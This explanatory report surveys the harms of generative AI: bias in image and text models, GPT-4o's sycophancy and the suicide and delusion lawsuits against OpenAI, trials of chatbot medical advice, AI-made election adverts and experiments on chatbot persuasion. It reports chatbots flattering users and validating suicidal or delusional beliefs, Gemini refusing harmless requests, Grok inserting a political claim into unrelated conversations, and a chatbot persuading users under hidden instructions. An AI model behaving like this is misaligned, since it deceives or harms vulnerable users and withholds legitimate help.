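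A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews linked two local publishers to scams, although none of the cited pages did so. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, and rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves. Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

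### Stereotyped pictures

If a user asks for "a judge" without specifying a gender, the generator has to supply one. If 80% of the training pictures labelled "judge" show men, a generator that copied those proportions would draw men 80% of the time. In practice the figure can be higher. Most generators make one estimate with the caption and one without it, then exaggerate the difference so that pictures fit their captions better. This also makes the pictures more typical and less varied.

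For the Bloomberg analysis *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, Nicoletti and Bass (2023) had Stable Diffusion generate 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the pictures, compared with 34% of judges in the United States, so the model exaggerated the profession's existing gender imbalance.

Google's attempt to correct such defaults caused a different error. In February 2024, users found that Gemini produced images of Black and Asian people when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore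 the feature that August.

Showing a mix of people is a sensible default when a user asks for a picture of "a doctor", because the request leaves the choice open. The same default is wrong for a German soldier in 1943, since the historical record largely determines who should appear. A system has to interpret the request to distinguish these cases, so a general rule in favour of variety is not enough.

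Video generation also reproduces old stereotypes. Rogers and Turk (2025), in Wired's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases*, reviewed 250 clips from OpenAI's video generator. It showed pilots, chief executives and professors as men, and flight attendants, receptionists and childcare workers as women. There were too few clips per prompt to measure exact proportions, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance.

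### Unequal answers

Bias in text is harder to see because users can't compare their answer with the one somebody else would have received. Researchers therefore test for it by changing one detail of a request and keeping the rest the same.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted these speakers 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of standard American English, and chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for them more often (28% against 23%). Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about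 Black people more positive but had not removed this prejudice, which testers would have missed if they had only asked the models about race.

Simple tests can also miss bias in the salary advice users get. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), by Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, found only small and mostly random differences when models given different personas answered exam questions. It found pronounced differences when the models were asked what salary an applicant should request. In one striking example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a male medical specialist in Denver and $280,000 for a woman with the same qualifications.

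Unequal treatment comes partly from the data. *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online pictures and text present women as younger than men across thousands of occupations and social roles. It also found that ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced when writing CVs, and rated older men highest when scoring them.

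Gender differences in how models summarise care records could affect who gets public services. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 people receiving adult social care in England, changed only the person's gender, and had models summarise both versions. From 29,616 pairs of summaries, he found that Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. One summary described a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the summary of the same notes for a woman stressed her independence.

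Rickman did not test whether social workers would give the woman less help after reading her summary, but councils allocate care according to need, so she could plausibly get less if the summary understates hers. Summaries of the same records by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference between men and women.

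## Can chatbots harm their users' health?

A chatbot can harm its users, for instance by encouraging a delusion or giving medical advice that leads them to delay treatment. Many people in distress turn to chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use general chatbots for their mental health, although some of these estimates come from surveys that covered only people who already used chatbots.

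### How user approval produces sycophancy

The scores that guide reinforcement learning combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Suppose a user writes, without evidence, that his colleagues are plotting against him. He may rate an answer that agrees with him higher than one that suggests other explanations. If users' ratings have enough weight in the score, training makes agreement more likely, even though nobody intended it to.

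GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

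OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well. User approval had also helped to train the model, so the user test could miss the same flaws that training had missed.

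OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who likes a reply today can't yet judge how a month of similar replies will affect them.

### Why long conversations are riskier

A language model continues the conversation so far, including its own replies, so if its first 50 replies describe a user's invention as a breakthrough, the next one most likely will too. A memory feature can carry this pattern into a new conversation. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

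*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that testers should judge whole conversations, because some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A test with one dangerous question and one answer can't detect this drift. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from a test that used long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. Its newest models were over 95% reliable and held up better than earlier models as the conversations grew longer.

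### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly validated those thoughts, claimed to know him better than his brother did, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger. It also allegedly continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts.

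*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the lawsuit counts 213 mentions of suicide by the son, Adam, and 1,275 by ChatGPT. A mention can be a warning, so ChatGPT's total doesn't measure how often it encouraged him. The allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages is more serious, because it would mean that the company's software had detected the danger.

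OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

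Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the cause of his death, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to it, since a bad reply is most dangerous to someone already at risk.

The complaint puts much of the blame on a change in OpenAI's instructions to its chatbot. It alleges that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. Refusing can also do harm, because it may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, but a chatbot that keeps talking has to respond safely throughout the conversation.

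### Jacob Irwin

The second case involves a delusion. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum and, according to the complaint, had no history of psychiatric episodes. Early in 2025 he sent ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day about work. In April he began discussing physics with it, and by May he believed he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

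ChatGPT allegedly called Irwin's theory "one of the most robust" of its kind. When he wrote that a talk with his mother had grounded him, it allegedly suggested that she couldn't understand the importance of his work. He sent 1,460 messages over two days in late May, about one every two minutes, and entered hospital with mania and psychosis that week. The complaint says he spent a total of 63 days in hospital, although the dates it lists add up to fewer than 60. It quotes a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". OpenAI did not discuss Irwin's claims in its November 2025 statement, which said only that the company was reviewing other new lawsuits.

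OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update about three weeks before those 1,460 messages, so the update can't be the whole explanation. Irwin had also been through a breakup and, according to the complaint, had gone days without sleep. Lack of sleep can trigger mania, and mania makes people sleep less and write more. Sending so many messages could therefore have been a symptom of mania as well as a cause.

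The risk of harm also grows with the number of messages. If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful (a rate invented for illustration), the chance of at least one such reply in 1,460 would be 1 − 0.999^1,460, or about 77%.

Similar allegations have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, partly over suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. But the number of lawsuits also depends on publicity and lawyers' interest, so it is a poor measure of how often such harm occurs.

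### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain signs of three problems, including suicidal planning, for which the estimate is 0.15%. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder, so that share is about 1.2 million people.

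| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. If the same shares applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, the numbers would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. But the shares may have changed since, because OpenAI has changed its models and expected to revise its methods.

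These estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Crisis lines also get calls from many suicidal people every week, because people call when they are already in trouble. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the problem, researchers would need to know how many of the users counted would have been suicidal or psychotic without it.

Some of the people counted may not be in danger. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some conversations by mistake. At an error rate of one user in 2,000 (again an invented rate), it would wrongly flag 400,000 of 800 million users. It would also miss people who never put their intentions into words.

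By the estimates, if ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 12,000 people a week.

### What doctors have reported

Researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem (11 cases), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The records also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

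Neither number is a rate. Only 126 patients had notes that mentioned chatbots, and staff did not routinely ask about them, so the researchers probably missed many harmful and helpful cases. The notes also can't show how patients would have done without a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, still considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, because a chatbot that tends to validate users' beliefs can strengthen a delusion.

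Individual cases give more detail but often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so Shah and Morrin treat the chatbot as one factor and not the primary cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she came to hospital with delusions of grandeur. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness.

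Chat logs can show how a delusion develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs from 19 people who believed that chatbots had harmed them. The study includes only logs with evidence of delusions, so it can describe what such conversations have in common but not how many users have them.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions arise when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that both agrees too readily and invents facts. This would explain why the same chatbot can be harmless for most people. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and *The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

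### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Controlled trials can separate a chatbot's effects from existing differences between the people who use it. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

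In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people keep wanting even when they enjoy them less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

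The result supports OpenAI's explanation of its April mistake, because ratings from a first conversation overstated how much people would like the warm versions later. It is weaker evidence that chatbots harm health. Six extra points of sadness is a mild effect, and people can be sad to lose something that was good for them. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, so making a chatbot friendlier does not always make people more attached to it.

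In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change.

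People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it than those who used it less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. However, participants chose how long to talk, so a bad week could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The two voices gave better results than text for the same amount of use, though this advantage faded among heavy users. This comparison isn't fully randomised either, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

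*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who still used the chatbots intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The link is small. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which in turn accounted for a drop of about 0.02 in well-being.

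Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone may, for example, turn to a chatbot after losing friends. The study also lost 63% of its original sample, and the people who dropped out may have fared differently from those who stayed.

### Evidence of benefit

Zhang and colleagues cite some studies, including De Freitas and colleagues (2026), that found AI companions reduce loneliness and help users feel heard. These findings need not contradict the less favourable ones, because a conversation with a chatbot can cheer someone up for an evening, but having one every evening for a year may take time away from friends.

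Chatbots built for therapy also seem to help with common mental illnesses, but *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* warns that information about their quality and safety is limited. Most of the earlier research used scripted chatbots, which follow rules written in advance. These chatbots can't improvise replies, such as praise for a theory of time travel, so evidence that they are safe doesn't carry over to ChatGPT. Østergaard is unimpressed by the therapy trials so far and wants chatbots to be tested like other treatments.

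### What would show that chatbots cause serious harm

The trials measured loneliness and attachment among ordinary users. They were far too small to detect a change in something as rare as a first psychotic episode. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has such an episode in a year, and that chatbot use doubles the risk. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

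Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the standard 5% significance level. With risks of 0.0001 and 0.0002, each group would need about 235,000 people, more than 60 times as many as Kirk and colleagues had in total. It would also be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot to see whether they became psychotic.

Chatbot companies could get closer to an answer by recording signs of distress, as well as approval, when they test new versions on randomly chosen groups of users. For example, a company could give half a million randomly chosen users a version meant to be less sycophantic. If signs of mania were less common among them than in a similar group using the existing version, that would be strong evidence that sycophancy contributes to mania. With users' consent, independent researchers could link the results to health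 records, which would include people who stopped using the chatbot when they fell ill.

Doctors can also check whether a patient's symptoms fade when the patient stops using a chatbot and return when the patient starts again. This pattern makes a causal link more likely, though medication and sleep usually change at the same time.

### Who seems most at risk

People with psychosis or bipolar disorder are probably at the highest risk of chatbot-related delusions, judging by the case reports and the Danish records. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit alleging such a case. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* also lists socially isolated people as at risk, because they have fewer friends to question what a chatbot tells them. Irwin's case, if the complaint is accurate, suggests that people with no record of mental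 illness can be harmed too. But a first episode of psychosis often comes in young adulthood, so he may have been vulnerable without knowing it.

Teenagers are a concern partly because so many of them use chatbots for mental health support. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had done so. Fang and colleagues found higher emotional dependence in people who trusted the chatbot more. None of these studies can yet quantify how much the risk rises for any group.

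### Medical advice

A chatbot's advice about physical symptoms can harm users by sending them to hospital unnecessarily or by keeping them at home when they need treatment. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what medical care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

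The Oxford-led team then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they suspected. The team collected 600 answers per group and also gave the full cases directly to the models.

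| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded in somewhat under half of cases. The groups using models identified the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

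The first part of the loss shown in the table is the drop in how often the models named a relevant condition, from 95% on average when they had the full case to 69% in conversation. Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

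The rest of the loss happened when participants turned the models' suggestions into answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at identifying the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

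The control group did no better at deciding where to seek care, so the study does not show that chatbots made those decisions worse. Participants were also only imagining their symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe them more fully or take a warning more seriously. The models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better.

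The models' scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how well participants would do with their help. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a standard test, about the conditions in the ten cases. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass. Several times, though, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a case while the participants using it scored below 20% on the case itself.

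The exam and the experiment measured different things. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, and the score depends only on the model's answer. In the experiment, members of the public decided what to mention, and the researchers scored what those people concluded. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores did not predict which cases real people would find difficult.

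A chatbot that questioned users as thoroughly as a doctor questions a patient could find out about many of the symptoms that people leave out. It would still have to persuade a worried person to choose the right explanation from several possible ones and act on it, and tests of diagnosis alone cannot measure whether it would succeed.

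## Do generative models harm elections and public knowledge?

Generative models can mislead voters in four ways. Campaigns can use them to fabricate videos of opponents. Chatbots can argue for a candidate, or give wrong answers to people asking about the news. Politicians can dismiss damaging but genuine recordings as AI-generated. Researchers have counted fabricated adverts and run large experiments on persuasion, but they know much less about whether any of this has changed an election result.

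### Fabricated scenes in campaign adverts

In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video it had made with AI of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. In it, he appears to look into the camera and call radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country. Talarico never filmed the video, but the words came from social media posts he had written years before. Reuters (2026) reports that the label "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in easy-to-miss type.

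Other adverts made up the words as well. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one from the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, in which Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action showed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud, and defended the advert as based on El-Sayed's public statements. Viewers can learn from such a disclosure that the scene is artificial, but not whether the candidate holds the views the advert gives him.

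The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. By October 11, there were 220, and $137 million had been spent on them. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, which implies about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the adverts.

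These counts miss adverts that nobody recognised as AI-made, because the Wesleyan team relied on news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing. They also include adverts that deceive no one, such as one in which the Tooth Fairy complains that she can't afford her job in New York under Governor Kathy Hochul. The spending therefore shows that campaigns have adopted the technology, but not how much of the money went on misleading adverts.

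More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Many were not legally required to carry one. No federal law deals specifically with AI-made adverts, though Solender counts four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in political adverts and 27 more that require disclosure.

Shortly before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that the ads' effect on the election was yet to be seen. Ordinary political advertising probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). A fabricated scene might do more than an ordinary attack advert because viewers seem to see the candidate condemn himself. To test this, researchers would have to show some voters the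 fabricated scene and others the same accusation made by a narrator.

### How the sceptics' case has held up

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They argued that people who want false stories can already find plenty, so a larger supply would change little. They also thought better-looking fakes would not matter much, since crude ones already worked, and that tailoring messages to individuals has only small effects.

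Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan supported this view with a review of 78 deepfakes from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* likewise noted that many of that year's misleading viral posts were "cheap fakes", real recordings deceptively edited without AI.

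This seems right as a judgement of 2024, and some later cases fit it too. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a wide margin.

The argument about supply is weaker for the American adverts of 2026. It concerns people who look for false stories, but television adverts reach people who didn't ask for them. The publishers have also changed, from anonymous accounts to party committees with money to spend on airtime. Without AI, a campaign can't cheaply produce a realistic speech that its opponent never gave. However, the sceptics' main claim was that such fakes would have little effect on voters, and the spending figures don't contradict that.

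### Scams that impersonate public figures

Criminals use the same techniques to make money. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) described scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest they profited from an investment. People who click usually land on a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

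The Commission found that millions of scam adverts produced billions of impressions in the EU. It faults Meta for not sufficiently assessing specific tactics such as impersonation, even though the risk changed little over the company's first four annual risk reports. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply.

The totals cover all scam adverts, so they don't show how many used AI. Scammers put celebrities' photographs next to invented quotations long before they could generate video. Generative models add to the risk because scammers can now show a celebrity recommending the investment in what sounds like the celebrity's own voice, and can quickly make another version of the advert when Meta removes the first.

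### Experiments on persuasion

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Early studies tested only written messages. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviews a study in which messages written by GPT-3 raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2% to 4%.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion through conversation with AI models. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

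People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards the position it argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. Telling the model about the participant's views and background added less than one point, as the sceptics would have predicted. Training for persuasion made a bigger difference. In one method, the team trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the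 effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any provider's safeguards.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

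| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented facts | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

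Not all training for persuasion reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations increased it, but did not make the models more persuasive. The last row suggests that falsehoods were a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of well-supported ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The combination would move opinion by 15.9 points, and the model would make 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

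Views about a policy are often easier to change than views about a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested conversations about real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support moved 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai, and about a third of that remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, which *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts at about four times the average effect of political adverts in 2016 and 2020.

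The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding difference was 8 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one had 2,118, and both used models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families. Americans may have changed their minds less because most already had firm opinions of Trump.

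A conversation with a model that argued for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised Canadians' intention to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the model avoided facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents, despite instructions to stick to facts.

Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. This could have made the model more convincing, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

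Later experiments have measured more than stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI conversations on 14,779 UK adults and found sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition with their name and email address. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions.

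### Why the results may not carry over to voters

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid, but a voter can close the window or never ask a chatbot about politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The total effect depends on the product of the two rates. If only 1% of voters have a conversation with a chatbot, and it changes the minds of 10% of them, it changes the minds of 0.1% of the electorate.

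In experiments on 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale up, since a campaign can buy more airtime but can't easily find more people willing to argue with a chatbot. Voters may also resent a campaign for using AI to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, and found penalties both for trying to persuade them and for using AI.

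A company that runs a popular chatbot can easily reach people. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball. The insertions were so crude that users noticed at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler attempt would work.

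Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

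| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was just 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

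The hidden instructions also had a downside for the chatbot's operator, because people in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and were less willing to keep using it.

I think this is the best evidence so far on everyday use, and it suggests that the survey experiments greatly overstate a chatbot's effect on people who aren't discussing politics with it. It doesn't cover voters who ask for advice, but such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and the most engaged people's views are the hardest to change.

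The experiment also gave the model deliberately restrained instructions and no special training for persuasion, so a determined company's model might be more persuasive. A one-point shift could still decide a close election. The Council of Europe's *Generative AI and democracy* (2026) argues that making the technology safe is not enough, because its effects on democracy also depend on who controls it.

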